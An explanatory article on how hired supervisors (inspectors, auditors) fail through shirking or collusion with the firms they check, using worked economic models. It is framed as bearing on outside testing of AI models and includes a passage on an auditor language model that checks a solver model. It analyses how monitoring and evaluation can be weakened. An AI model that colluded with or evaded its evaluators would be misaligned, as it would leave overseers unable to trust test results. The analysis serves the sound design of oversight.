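# Shirking and Collusion by Hired Supervisors, and What They Mean for AI Testing

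## Two ways a hired supervisor can fail

In economics, a principal-supervisor-agent relationship is one in which a principal hires a supervisor to find out the truth about an agent. Shareholders hire an auditor to check a manager's accounts, and a government appoints a regulator to examine an electricity company's costs. When outside testers search an AI company's models for dangerous capabilities, the public or its regulator is the principal, the testers are the supervisor, and the company is the agent. The principal needs a supervisor because the agent knows things that the principal does not, and often has good reasons to keep them quiet.

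*Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) models a factory that pollutes and a corruptible inspector whose job is to monitor it. Suppose the state sends such an inspector to find out whether the factory is dumping waste illegally. She can fail the state by not looking, or by finding the waste pipe and taking a bribe to keep quiet about it. Either way, the state receives a null report, meaning a report that she found nothing.

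### Hidden effort

A supervisor shirks when she puts less effort into searching than the principal wants, without any deal with the agent. An inspector, for example, can glance over the yard and go home, or she can sample every drain, read the waste records and come back at night when the pumps are running. Her search effort, p, is the probability that she finds evidence when there is something to find. The burden on her, E(p), in hours and discomfort, rises faster and faster as p increases, since an obvious leak takes ten minutes to find and the last hidden pipe may take a week. The state cannot verify p because it does not observe her search.

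*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) gives a simple example of the problem. An employer sends a worker into a goldmine and cannot see whether he works hard, at a personal cost of 10, or takes it easy, at a cost of zero. Hard work makes a rich find, worth $2,000, more likely than a poor one, worth $500, but luck also matters, so a poor find does not prove that he shirked. On a fixed wage he shirks, because hard work earns him nothing extra. The employer can fix this by paying nothing for a poor find and just enough for a rich one to make hard work worthwhile for the worker.

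Like the miner, an inspector on a flat salary has little reason to search hard, but paying only for findings works less well for her than for the miner. If the factory is clean, even the most careful search turns up nothing, and she earns nothing for it. She can also hide what she finds, whereas the employer in the example sees all the gold the miner finds.

### Side deals

A side deal, or collusion, is a hidden agreement in which the agent gives the supervisor something of value, not necessarily cash, in return for a favourable report or for not searching. *Jean Tirole* (2014), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper on that year's economics prize, uses "bribe" as shorthand for any compensation or favour, and gives the example of a regulated firm that offers its regulator a lucrative job.

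The amount the agent will pay depends on its stake, F, which is what it loses if the supervisor reports the evidence. The value of that payment to the supervisor also depends on the deal efficiency, k, which is the share of each unit paid that reaches the supervisor as value. For cash, k may be close to 1. A vague promise of a job in three years is presumably worth much less to the inspector than it costs the factory.

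Side deals are also fragile because no court will enforce a bribe, as Burguet, Ganuza and Montalvo (2016) explain in *The microeconomics of corruption*, a survey of thirty years of research. A factory that has paid cannot sue an inspector who reports it anyway, and an inspector who has kept quiet cannot sue for her money. Parties who meet repeatedly can get around this, since whoever cheats loses the later deals. Each can also keep evidence against the other, though using it means incriminating oneself. Drawing on work by Buccirossi and Spagnolo, Burguet and colleagues point out that if the law spares a party who confesses, the threat to confess becomes believable, so a leniency policy meant to break up bribery can end up holding the deal together.

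The agent and supervisor can collude after the search, when the agent pays to suppress evidence the supervisor has found, or before it, when the agent pays the supervisor not to look. The timing also matters because defences against one kind of collusion do not automatically work against the other.

### Evidence that can be hidden and evidence that can be invented

How an inspector can misreport a finding depends on whether the evidence is hard or soft. Baliga (1999), in *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information*, describes hard information as verifiable but possible to hide. The inspector can conceal a laboratory result, but she cannot make one up. Nobody can verify soft information, such as her impression that the managers are careless, so she can report whatever she chooses. Things that look like measurements are sometimes soft too. Baliga quotes Melville Dalton's 1959 study of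 a plant where the solution in a series of vats was about three times the ideal strength, too hot, and flowing at double the expected rate. The chemists sampled it at regular intervals and showed that every reading was perfect by "graphite analysis", which meant making up the figures with a pencil.

With hard evidence, the inspector can hide a violation but cannot invent one, so any violation she reports is real and only a report of no violation is in doubt. With soft information, she can also threaten to report an invented violation at a clean factory, which economists call extortion. Burguet and colleagues point out that bribery penalises bad behaviour, while extortion penalises good behaviour. They cite a model by Khalil and colleagues in which a principal facing both may do best to tolerate some bribery in order to prevent extortion.

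Limited liability is the limit, set by the supervisor's wealth or by law, on how much a principal can make the supervisor pay. Without it, the state could threaten the inspector with a ruinous fine for any violation that surfaced later, and even a small chance of that happening would keep her honest. But a real inspector has a modest salary, and raising the fine beyond what she can pay does not deter her any further.

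### Tirole's three layers

The economist Jean Tirole modeled side deals in his 1986 paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls the first formal game-theoretic analysis of collusion in hierarchies. The standard theory had only a principal and an agent. Tirole added a supervisor between them who sometimes has hard evidence that the agent's task is easy, and who may take the agent's money to hide it.

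In the 1986 version, the supervisor and the agent dislike risk, liability is unlimited, and side payments lose no value when they change hands. Tirole's 1992 version, which Baliga sets out, drops the dislike of risk, limits liability, and has side payments lose some of their value. This version is easier to follow with numbers, and the ones here are only illustrative. A principal wants one unit of a good. The agent's cost of supplying it is either 100 or 60, with equal chances, and only the agent knows which. To get the good in every case, the principal has to offer 100, which gives a low-cost agent a profit of 40.

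Now the principal hires a supervisor who, when the cost is low, obtains proof of it with probability 0.8. If this supervisor is honest, the principal pays 60 instead of 100 when the proof is found, and the average bill falls from 100 to 84. But a low-cost agent would lose 40 if the proof came out, so it will offer up to 40 to suppress it. With k = 0.5, that offer is worth 20 to the supervisor, and the principal has to pay the supervisor 20 for each proof to match it. The average bill is then 92, so the supervisor is still worth hiring but saves half as much as an honest one. With k = 1, the supervisor saves nothing.

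A contract is collusion-proof if it leaves no side deal that would benefit both the supervisor and the agent. In Tirole's model, the principal always does best with such a contract. Burguet and colleagues list cases where this does not hold. For example, if the principal does not know how corruptible the supervisor is, allowing some bribery can be better than paying everybody enough to prevent it. The principal can also reduce what the agent gains from collusion. A firm that recovers most of its costs from the state, whatever they are, gains little by hiding that they are low, so it has little reason to bribe anyone. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, this is why the literature after Tirole so often recommends weak incentives for the agent when collusion is a threat.

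Baliga showed that the supervisor remains useful when the information is soft. The principal asks the supervisor and the agent separately whether the supervisor has learned that the cost is low. If their answers differ, neither gets paid. If both answer yes, the supervisor collects the reward, and if both answer no, the agent gets the high price and the supervisor gets nothing. The principal pays the same on average as with hard evidence. However, a supervisor who has learned nothing earns zero whether they admit it or lie, so they are indifferent between the two. The scheme also requires the agent to know what the supervisor has seen.

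These models leave out the supervisor's effort. In Tirole's, the proof arrives with a fixed probability, 0.8 in the example, whatever the supervisor does. Burguet and colleagues make this point about the model of regulation that Tirole published with Jean-Jacques Laffont in 1991. It takes the agency's chance of learning something as given, although finding things out may take effort, and getting the agency to make that effort is then a separate problem. Asseyer (2020) observes that the later collusion literature also treats the supervisor's information as outside the principal's control. Asseyer's own model gives the principal a say in what the supervisor learns, which is closer to the situation of an inspector at a factory gate, but it still leaves out the inspector's choice of how hard to look.

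The early literature studied only collusion, because its models left out effort and so could not include shirking. Other work covers shirking but not collusion. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (2026) studies how a principal should arrange for workers to monitor one another, and finds that the best arrangement is a chain that starts with the worker whose task the principal can most easily check herself. It leaves collusion among the workers to future research, but suggests that those higher in the chain might need incentives strong enough to withstand the largest bribe from those below.

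Some economists studied shirking and collusion together in the 1990s. Mookherjee and Png put pollution, bribery and the inspector's effort into one model. Strausz (1997), in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship*, studied monitoring that nobody can commit to in advance. Hiring a supervisor still benefited the principal, partly because it let the principal commit to a wider range of wage schemes. When Strausz added collusion, it reduced that advantage.

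### Three reasons for finding nothing

From the state's side of the desk, all of this comes down to one line on a form: no violation found. There may have been no violation. There may have been one, and the inspector did not look, or not hard enough. Or she found it and suppressed it. Accounting researchers have a definition that separates the last two. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, quote DeAngelo's formulation of 1981, in which audit quality is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach and reports it. Shirking lowers the chance of discovery. Collusion after the search lowers the chance of a report. (A bribe not to look lowers the chance of discovery, and so resembles laziness from the outside.)

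Let q be the chance, before any inspection, that the factory is in violation, and let s be the share of her findings that the inspector suppresses. A violation then comes to light with probability p(1 − s). By Bayes' rule, the chance that there is a violation after a null report is

q[1 − p(1 − s)] / [1 − q·p(1 − s)]

Take a hundred factories, half of them in violation, so that q = 0.5, and send three different inspectors round.

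| Inspector | p | s | Violations reported | Null reports | Violators among the null reports | Chance of a violation after a null report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diligent and honest | 0.8 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 0.17 |
| Lazy and honest | 0.2 | 0 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 0.44 |
| Diligent and corrupt | 0.8 | 0.75 | 10 | 90 | 40 | 0.44 |

A null report from the first inspector lowers the probability of a violation from 0.5 to about 0.17. A null report from either of the other two lowers it only to 0.44. The result is the same for both because effort and suppression enter the formula only through the product p(1 − s). An inspector with p = 0.4 who suppresses half of what she finds would also give 0.44. The state therefore cannot tell from the report alone whether it has hired a lazy inspector or a corrupt one.

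Collecting many reports does not help much. If the state knows that half of all factories are in violation, ten reported violations in a hundred suggest that something is wrong with the inspections, but not what. If the state does not know the share in violation, q, it cannot tell even that, because a perfect and honest inspector would also report ten in a hundred where only one factory in ten breaks the law. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) warn about this in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats*, using the example of a division head who reports few breaches of the company's code of conduct to headquarters. The low number alone may not show how well anyone was watching.

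The two failures need different remedies. A lazy inspector needs a reason to search. Paying a corrupt inspector for more hours would waste money, because she already searches and needs a reason to report what she finds. The lazy inspector probably misses violations that are hard to see, while the corrupt one leaves out those that factories will pay most to hide, which are likely to be the worst. The table treats suppression as random, so the two figures of 0.44 may represent quite different amounts of poison in the river.

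## When one reward prevents both failures

The state can pay the inspector a reward R for each violation she reports. This gives her a reason to search, because she can earn R only by finding a violation, and a reason to turn down bribes, because she loses R if she keeps quiet. Whether one amount is right for both purposes depends on the numbers.

### The baseline model

This example uses the factory and the inspector again, with numbers made up to keep the arithmetic easy. The factory is in violation with probability q = 0.5. If the inspector reports a violation, the factory loses its stake, F = 100. Deal efficiency is k = 0.8, so a bribe of 100 is worth 80 to her. Searching with effort p costs her E(p) = 50p². The evidence is hard.

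She finds a violation with probability qp, so the reward brings her qpR on average. She chooses p to make

qpR − E(p)

as large as possible. Suppose she raises p by 0.01. Her average income rises by 0.01 × qR, and her cost rises by about 0.01 × E′(p), where E′(p) is the rate at which the cost is climbing at that level of effort. She keeps adding effort until the gain and the cost are equal:

E′(p) = qR

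With E(p) = 50p², E′(p) is 100p, so 100p = 0.5R and p = 0.005R. Every extra 10 in reward raises her chance of finding a violation by five percentage points, up to a reward of 200, where p reaches 1.

Now suppose she has found the waste pipe. The factory will pay up to 100 to keep it quiet, and that is worth 80 to her. If she accepts, she gives up R. She therefore refuses every offer the factory could make if

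R ≥ kF

which here means a reward of at least 80. (An expected penalty for taking bribes would bring the figure down.)

At a reward of 80, p is 0.4. If the state sends her to a hundred factories, fifty of them in violation, she reports twenty. Per factory, the state pays her 16 on average and her search costs her 8, so she gains 8. The state would like to recover that 8 by charging her for the job, but limited liability prevents this. A null report lowers the chance of a violation from 0.5 to 0.375.

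### Which condition sets the reward

The table compares three rewards, for an inspector who reports everything she finds.

| Reward R | Search effort p | Violations found in 100 factories | Average payout per factory | Is R at least as good as any bribe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2 | 10 | 4 | No |
| 80 | 0.4 | 20 | 16 | Yes |
| 120 | 0.6 | 30 | 36 | Yes |

Suppose the state wants p = 0.6. It has to pay 120 to get that much search, and 120 is already more than any bribe is worth to the supervisor, so preventing collusion costs the state nothing extra. Economists say that the search condition binds, meaning that it determines the reward.

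If the state wanted only p = 0.2, a reward of 40 would get an honest inspector to search that much. But the factory can offer her more than 40 to collude, so the state has to pay 80. She then searches twice as hard as the state wanted, and the average payout is four times as large. The collusion condition binds whenever the state wants p below 0.4, the amount of search that a reward of 80 produces.

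How much the state wants inspectors to search depends on V, the value to the state of a reported violation. The state's average net gain is qp(V − R), and since p rises in proportion to R, the gain is largest when R is half of V. If V is 240, the best reward is 120, which is more than the 80 needed to prevent bribery, so the state can ignore bribery. If V is 80, the best reward for an honest inspector is 40, which gives the state an average net gain of 4 per factory. If the state must raise the reward to 80 to prevent bribery, the reward equals V and the state gains nothing by inspecting.

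When violations are rare, shirking is harder to prevent than bribery. If only one factory in ten is in violation, a reward of 80 still stops bribery, but it produces a search effort of 0.08, because the supervisor is usually searching a clean factory. To get p = 0.6, the state would have to offer 600. Its average payout would still be 36, but in fewer and much larger payments.

The two conditions also require the state to know different things. To get a given amount of search, it needs some idea of q and the cost of searching. To prevent side deals, it needs to know F and k. If it doesn't know k, it can set the reward equal to F, since a bribe is never worth more to the supervisor than it costs the factory. In the example, the state would then pay 100 and get p = 0.5, even if it wanted less search.

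Açıkgöz (2018), in *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies under Moral Hazard*, finds a similar division in a model where a supervisor checks a worker's output at a fixed cost to herself. Suppose that hard work costs the worker 10 and succeeds half the time, and that an inspection produces proof of the result with probability 0.8. The worker then stands to lose 25 if the supervisor proves that output was low, so the employer has to pay the supervisor 25 for each such proof to keep her honest, or 10 on average. If inspecting costs her less than 10, that payment is also enough to make her inspect. If it costs more, her pay has to rise to cover it. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) reach a related conclusion in an extension of Tirole's model: when supervision costs little and is likely to produce information, the employer can ignore whether the supervisor will search.

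### Why hire a supervisor at all

In the baseline model, the state cannot itself inspect the factory. Strausz found that a principal who can monitor benefits from hiring a supervisor who may shirk or take bribes, even when both have identical means of monitoring.

One reason is that a principal may have trouble keeping her promises. Suppose an employer offers a worker a bonus of 30 if an inspection proves that he worked hard. If she inspects in private and finds the proof, she saves 30 by saying nothing. The worker expects this, so the bonus does not motivate him. As Açıkgöz explains the argument, a supervisor solves the problem because the employer can pay the supervisor to reveal the proof, so the worker can expect to get his bonus. Will (1998), in *External vs Internal Monitors*, likewise describes hiring a supervisor in Strausz's model as a commitment to reveal evidence.

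The other reason is that the employer now has two contracts to adjust. When she monitors the worker herself, she can change only his wage. With a supervisor, she can set the worker's pay so that he works and the supervisor's pay so that the supervisor monitors him.

Collusion limits how large the reward can be. Strausz used it to derive an upper limit on rewards, where other models assume one. The following example from the baseline model only illustrates how such a limit can arise. Suppose the state raises the reward to 150. The inspector could propose that a clean factory dump some waste and let her catch it. The factory would lose 100. She could cover that loss by paying the factory 125, since a fifth of any side payment is lost, and keep the remaining 25. Requiring hard evidence wouldn't prevent this, because the violation would be real.

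Any reward above 125 makes this kind of staged violation profitable, even before counting what the factory saves by dumping. So the state can safely use rewards between 80 and 125, which produce search efforts between 0.4 and 0.625. If only one factory in ten is in violation, a reward of 125 produces an effort of 0.125. Reaching p = 0.6 would take a reward of 600, far above the safe limit.

Strausz found that the advantage of having two contracts makes the supervisor worth hiring even with collusion. But collusion makes the employer's promises to the worker less credible. The employer in the example could pay the supervisor to hide the proof and still save most of the 30. In Açıkgöz's model, the employer can rule this out only by paying the worker at least as much when the supervisor reports nothing as when she proves that his output was high. The worker's pay then depends only on avoiding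 proof of low output.

### When collusion costs nothing

With hard evidence, the principal can sometimes avoid the cost of collusion altogether. Kessler (2000), in *On monitoring and collusion in hierarchies*, shows this for a principal who hires a supervisor to monitor how hard an agent works. Angelucci and Russo (2012), in *Moral Hazard in Hierarchies and Soft Information*, restate the result and explain that it holds because the principal pays the agent only when the supervisor proves that the agent worked hard.

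Suppose that hard work costs the worker 10 and that the supervisor gets proof of how he worked, good or bad, with probability 0.8. The employer pays him 12.5 for proof of hard work and nothing otherwise, so if he works hard he gets 10 on average, which just covers his effort. A worker who has slacked off gets nothing whether the supervisor proves it or reports that she found no evidence, so he has no reason to bribe her to hide the proof. If he has worked hard, she could threaten to hide the proof unless he shares his bonus, but Angelucci and Russo point out that a tiny payment to her for proof of hard work removes that threat.

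This works because a null report is bad news for the agent. In the baseline model it is good news, so the factory will pay for one. To copy Kessler's solution, the state would have to license only factories that the inspector had proved clean. A dumping factory would then gain nothing by suppressing her findings. That proof would be difficult to get. It is fairly easy to imagine evidence that a worker turned up and did his job, but much harder to imagine evidence that a factory has no hidden pipe anywhere.

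Kessler's result also has little bearing on shirking. In Angelucci and Russo's version, the supervisor gets evidence with a fixed probability, without any effort. In an earlier version of the work, *Optimal Monitoring in Hierarchical Relationships* (2000), Kessler finds that the frequency of monitoring does not matter either, as long as nobody can forge the evidence. This makes sense because the employer in the example could pay 50 for proof that turned up only one time in five and still pay 10 on average.

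An employer who only wants the worker to work hard can therefore manage with a supervisor who seldom finds anything. The state in the baseline model cannot, because it is paying for the chance to find out which factories are dumping. If looking for evidence cost the supervisor 4 in the worker example, a tiny payment would no longer be enough, and she would need 5 for each proof of hard work. The employer's average bill would rise by 4 to cover the search, and preventing collusion would still add nothing to it.

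### Rewards for false accusations

In the example so far, the inspector cannot invent a violation. If she can, a reward of 80 gives her a reason to report every factory in the district without inspecting any of them. She would earn 80 for each one, compared with an average of 8, after costs, for searching honestly.

In *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell (2001) study this problem in a model that combines bribery, extortion and framing, their word for actually reporting an innocent person. High rewards discourage bribery, because an enforcer who stays silent gives up more. They also encourage framing, because an enforcer can earn the reward with a false report as well as an honest one.

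In the main example, the fines for the offence, for bribery and for framing are each $10,000. The state detects 10 percent of bribes and 6 percent of framings. Framing isn't worthwhile if the reward is $638 or less, and bribery isn't worthwhile if it is $8,000 or more, so no single reward prevents both. The state does best by paying $638 and tolerating bribery, and a caught offender then pays the enforcer a bribe of $7,546 instead of the fine.

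The best reward changes if there are fewer chances to frame people and enforcers are weaker bargainers. Weaker bargaining means smaller bribes, so offenders get off more lightly and bribery does more damage. Polinsky and Shavell's second example makes both changes, and the best reward rises to $9,600. Bribery disappears, but innocent people now pay $9,386 to avoid a false report. In the model, the best reward is always either the highest that deters framing or the lowest that deters bribery. A reward between the two leads to extortion without preventing bribery.

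Polinsky and Shavell also conclude that the state should not punish extortion at all. An enforcer who can no longer profit from threatening to frame someone will frame them and collect the reward, which is worse for the victim. Polinsky and Shavell accept that this conclusion depends on their assumptions. For example, if framing someone takes effort, punishing extortion could reduce the number of attempts.

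Angelucci and Russo show that when the supervisor's information is soft and she and the agent can make deals only after he has acted, they will agree on whichever report pays them best, whatever she saw. The principal then learns nothing from the report. It does better if they can also make deals beforehand, because it can then reward both of them when it sees a good outcome, such as high profits. The supervisor now wants the agent to work hard, and to persuade him she has to promise not to extort money from him later. This works only if the principal can observe the outcome without her help, and a state that could trace waste in a river to a factory would have little need for an inspector.

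Even honest inspectors with hard evidence may search inefficiently when rewards are high. Polinsky and Shavell compare the problem to overfishing. Each inspector ignores the fact that catching an offender leaves one fewer for the others, so together they may search too much. They may also neglect unrewarded work that helps everyone, such as passing on a useful tip. Because income from rewards is unpredictable, the state may have to pay more overall to attract people to the job.

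### When searching removes the findings

In the baseline model, the chance of a violation is 0.5 however hard the inspector searches. But a factory that expects a thorough inspection may decide not to dump. That would keep the river cleaner and reduce the income of an inspector who is paid for finding violations.

Buechel and Muehlheusser model this with an authority that can see how many offenders the inspector catches, but not how hard she searches or how many offenders there are. Suppose that the savings from dumping are spread evenly between 0 and 100 across factories, and that a factory loses 100 if she reports it. If she catches a factory that dumps with probability p, a factory dumps when its saving is greater than 100p. The share of factories that dump is then 1 − p, and the share she catches is p(1 − p).

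At p = 0.2, eighty factories in a hundred dump and she catches sixteen. At p = 0.8, only twenty dump, and she again catches sixteen. The authority sees the same number in both cases, so it has to pay her the same. Searching at 0.8 takes her sixteen times as much work as searching at 0.2, so she chooses 0.2. She catches the most at p = 0.5, when fifty factories dump and she finds twenty-five of them. Buechel and Muehlheusser prove that no payment based on the number caught, however generous, can get her to search harder than p = 0.5, so at least half of the factories will go on dumping.

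With a simple reward R for each violation and the baseline search cost, her best choice is p = R/(2(R + 50)), which stays below 0.5 however large the reward. A reward of 80 gives about 0.31, compared with 0.4 when the number of violations was fixed, and a reward of 1,000 gives 0.48. The reward of 80 still makes her refuse bribes, because once she has found a pipe, her choice depends only on the bribe and the reward. The state can therefore prevent collusion with this kind of reward and still not get the level of search it wants.

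Heavier fines on factories do not raise the ceiling. If the factory's loss doubles to 200, fewer factories dump at any given level of search, but the number the inspector catches now peaks at p = 0.25. In this example, half of the factories still dump at that peak, as before. With other distributions of savings, Buechel and Muehlheusser find that a heavier fine can even leave more offenders. Doubling the loss also doubles what the factory will pay in bribes, so the state would need a reward of 160 to keep the inspector honest.

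The ceiling comes from deterrence, so it disappears when few offenders can be deterred. In one of Buechel and Muehlheusser's examples, 84 percent of people would offend even if they were certain to be caught, and the number of detections keeps rising with the inspector's effort up to p = 1. The baseline model is a better guide to such cases, and to violations that the agent does not know about and so cannot decide to avoid.

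An inspector who cares about pollution responds differently to rewards. Suppose each dumping factory bothers her as much as losing 80 would. With no reward, she searches at 0.8. If the state offers her 80 for each violation she reports, she cuts her effort to about 0.62. She still cares just as much about pollution in the model, but she now earns money from violations, and a very thorough search leaves too few of them. To get more than 0.8, the state would have to charge her for each violation she finds.

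The state may not know which kind of inspector it has. Buechel and Muehlheusser suggest that it could learn something by making searches easier or harder, since easier searches lead a money-minded inspector to report more violations and a strongly motivated one to report fewer. The more direct remedy is to observe violations some other way. They give the example of schools, where good grades may mean that everyone is working hard or that teachers and pupils have quietly agreed to take it easy. Many German states responded by introducing tests that every school had to take.

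## When the hope of a bribe is what makes the supervisor search

If the state pays its inspector a flat salary and no reward for findings, an honest inspector in the baseline model has no reason to search. A corrupt one does, because she must find something before anyone will bribe her to keep quiet about it.

### Searching for something to sell

The numbers are the same as before. Half of the factories are in violation, a factory loses 100 if the inspector reports it, a bribe of 100 is worth 80 to her, and searching costs her 50p². Assume she can take the whole gain from a deal, so when she finds the waste pipe, the factory pays her the full 100. Let L be the penalty for collusion, meaning the punishment she can expect on average for taking a bribe. If the state catches one bribe-taker in ten and the punishment is as bad as losing 400, L is 40.

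Each violation she finds is then worth 80 − L to her. As with a reward, she keeps adding effort until the extra cost equals the extra income, which gives

p = 0.005(80 − L)

| Penalty L | Value of a finding to her | Search effort p | Violations found in 100 factories | Violations reported | Average loss to a factory in violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0.4 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| 40 | 40 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
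| 60 | 20 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no penalty, she searches exactly as hard as an honest inspector who gets a reward of 80. Raising the penalty from 0 to 60 cuts her search from 0.4 to 0.1. At a penalty of 80, a bribe is no longer worth taking, so corruption ends, but she also stops searching because bribes were her only reason to search.

A penalty does some good when the state also pays a reward. Suppose the reward is 40. Without a penalty, the supervisor ignores it, takes bribes worth 80 and searches at 0.4. As the penalty rises to 40, her search falls to 0.2, but a bribe is then worth no more to her than the reward, so she reports what she finds, which is ten violations in a hundred factories. Raising the penalty further has no effect on her search.

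The penalty helps the state in the earlier example that had to pay 80 to prevent bribery and so gained nothing by inspecting. With a penalty of 40, it can pay 40 and gain 4 per factory, just as it would with an honest inspector. A state that wants p = 0.6 has to pay 120 anyway, so it gains nothing from the penalty. Making the penalty large enough is difficult. If the state catches only one bribe-taker in a hundred, an average penalty of 40 requires a punishment as bad as losing 4,000, which limited liability may rule out.

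She may also be unable to take the whole gain. If she and the factory split it evenly, the bribe is 50, which is worth 40 to her, and she searches at 0.2. A reward then changes her behaviour even when it is too small to stop the bribery. With a reward of 40, she turns down any bribe below 50, so they bargain between 50 and 100 and settle at 75. That is worth 60 to her, and her search rises to 0.3. The state still learns nothing, and the factory pays for the extra search through the larger bribe.

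### When the agent reacts

So far, the number of violations has not depended on what the inspector did. In *Ex-ante and Ex-post Corruption*, Motta (2009) studies an agent who can respond to the inspector, a taxpayer who hides part of his income. Suppose the tax rate t is 30 percent, and a taxpayer whom the inspector reports must pay the tax plus a fine f of another 30 percent of what he hid. Hiding 100 saves him 30 for certain, but costs him 60 if she finds the evidence. He pays that 60 either to the state or to her as a bribe, because she takes the whole gain from a deal.

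If he expected her to search at 0.6, hiding income would lose him money, so he would declare everything. But then there would be nothing to find, and she would not bother to search. If he expected 0.4, he would hide everything he could, and she would search harder. The only stable point is 0.5, where hiding and declaring are equally good for him. In general,

p = t / (t + f)

Nothing in this formula depends on the inspector's pay or penalties. They determine how much he hides, because she will search at 0.5 only if she expects to find enough to make it worthwhile. When bribery is going on, the average amount hidden, e, is

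e = E′(p) / [(t + f) − l(c + t + g)]

Here l is the chance that the authorities discover the bribe, c is her penalty for taking it, and g is his penalty for paying it, with both penalties expressed as a share of the hidden income. The denominator is her gain from each unit of hidden income she finds. If the state raises c, that gain falls, so he has to hide more income for her to search as hard as before.

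The state can also let the supervisor keep a share r of the money she recovers. Bribery pays as long as (1 − r)(t + f), the money that the two of them keep from the state, exceeds the expected penalties, l(c + t + g). Once bribery stops, her gain per unit is r(t + f), and the amount hidden is E′(p)/[r(t + f)].

The table uses Motta's equations with illustrative numbers, with l = 0.1, g = 0.3 and the same search cost as before. Search is 0.5 in every row.

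| Her share r | Her penalty c | Bribery? | Average income hidden | Tax lost | What the state gets back, after paying her share | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.4 | Yes | 100 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 2.4 | Yes | 167 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 1/3 | 3.4 | No | 250 | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 5/6 | 0.4 | No | 100 | 30 | 5 | 25 |

Starting from the first row, the state can end bribery in two ways. If it raises the penalty, hidden income climbs from 100 to 250 on the way. If it raises her share instead, hidden income stays at 100. This is Motta's argument for preferring rewards to penalties when the deal comes after the search. (For deals made beforehand, Motta prefers penalties.)

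In the last column, the state ends up 25 short in every row, because the extra fines or recovered tax exactly offset the extra evasion. Motta proves that this holds in general, so social welfare in the model is the same with or without bribery. As Motta acknowledges, the result comes from counting a bribe as a mere transfer of money. If the state thinks that bribery and evasion do harm in themselves, for instance by weakening its ability to regulate the economy, it should get rid of them.

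In the baseline, a heavier penalty reduces search and leaves the number of violations unchanged, while in Motta's model it leaves search unchanged and increases violations. Most real cases probably fall in between, with search falling and violations rising. In the earlier example where factories' savings from dumping were spread evenly between 0 and 100, an inspector who hopes for bribes worth 80 searches at a rate of about 0.31, and 69 factories in a hundred dump. If a penalty of 60 leaves those bribes worth only 20, she searches at a rate of 0.14 and 86 factories dump.

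Motta's result fits a wider pattern in what game theorists call inspection games, where one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this pattern the strategic incentive effect. When each side tries to outwit the other, changing one side's incentives changes only the other side's behaviour, so heavier punishments for offenders lead to fewer inspections and do not reduce crime.

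Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same pattern for a pair of language models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. Suppose the auditor gains 10 for catching a bad answer, loses 2 for each check, and loses another 2 for a false alarm. In equilibrium the solver then behaves well two times in three. Doubling the gain from a catch raises this to 82 percent without changing how often the auditor checks, while a harsher penalty for the solver only makes the auditor check less often. Since the equilibrium is unstable, Agarwal and colleagues keep changing the rewards during training. With a small language model, this cut hallucinations on programming benchmarks by as much as 52 percent. Their game has no side deals, so it shows how penalties can weaken checking even when the checker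 is honest.

### Reasons to tolerate bribery

Before Motta, Mookherjee and Png reached the surprising conclusion that a higher penalty for corruption can do harm. In their model of the factory and the inspector, it can cause more pollution. They still concluded that bribery is an inefficient way to get an inspector to monitor, and that society should wipe it out.

The baseline gives a simple reason to agree with them, because a reward there achieves whatever bribery does, and does it better. An inspector who takes bribes of 100 searches at 0.4, and so does one who gets a reward of 80. Either way, the factory loses 100 when she finds the pipe. If that loss is a fine, the state can collect 100, pay her 80 and keep 20, and it also learns about the pipe. If it is a bribe, the 20 is lost in the handover and the state learns nothing.

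Arguments for tolerating bribery must therefore explain why the state cannot pay the reward. Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2006), in *Allowing the lesser of two evils*, observe that several papers, including Mookherjee and Png's, make bribery worth allowing by restricting the contracts available to the principal. So the case for wiping out bribery presumably depends on the state being free to pay whatever reward is needed.

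Suppose the state's budget does not allow a reward above 40. The state could add a penalty of 40, which would end bribery but leave the inspector searching at 0.2, so a dumping factory would expect to lose 20. If the state did nothing about bribery, she would search at 0.4 and the factory would expect to lose 40. Tolerating bribery would therefore double the deterrence but produce no reports, while the penalty would produce ten reports for every hundred factories.

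Che (1995), in *Revolving Doors and the Optimal Tolerance for Agency Collusion*, gives a different reason. A regulator may monitor harder to improve her chances of a profitable side deal with the firm, and some of these deals fail. Suppose that half fail in the baseline, because the factory refuses to pay or someone loses their nerve, and that the inspector then reports the violation. A finding is now worth 40 to her on average, so she searches at 0.2. In a hundred factories she finds ten violations, sells five and reports five. The state pays nothing for those five reports, and an honest inspector on the same salary would have made none. Five is the most she would report in this example, because if fewer deals fail, she searches harder but reports a smaller share, and if more fail, she searches less.

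Che applies similar reasoning to regulators who hope for a job in the industry. A regulator may develop skills the firm will want, which can make her better at regulating it, or she may regulate more aggressively to show the firm how much she knows.

How much a corrupt inspector deters also depends on how well she bargains. Suppose an honest but lazy inspector finds a violation on one routine visit in ten, so that a dumping factory expects to lose 10. A corrupt inspector who can extract a bribe of B searches hard enough to find the violation with probability 0.004B, so the factory expects to lose 0.004B². At a bribe of 50, this is also 10. The factory expects to lose more if she can extract more than 50, but only 3.6 if she settles for 30, in which case corruption has made dumping cheaper. An inspector eager for bribes may also deter dumping indirectly, since a factory that expects her could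 install cleaner equipment in advance to leave her less to find.

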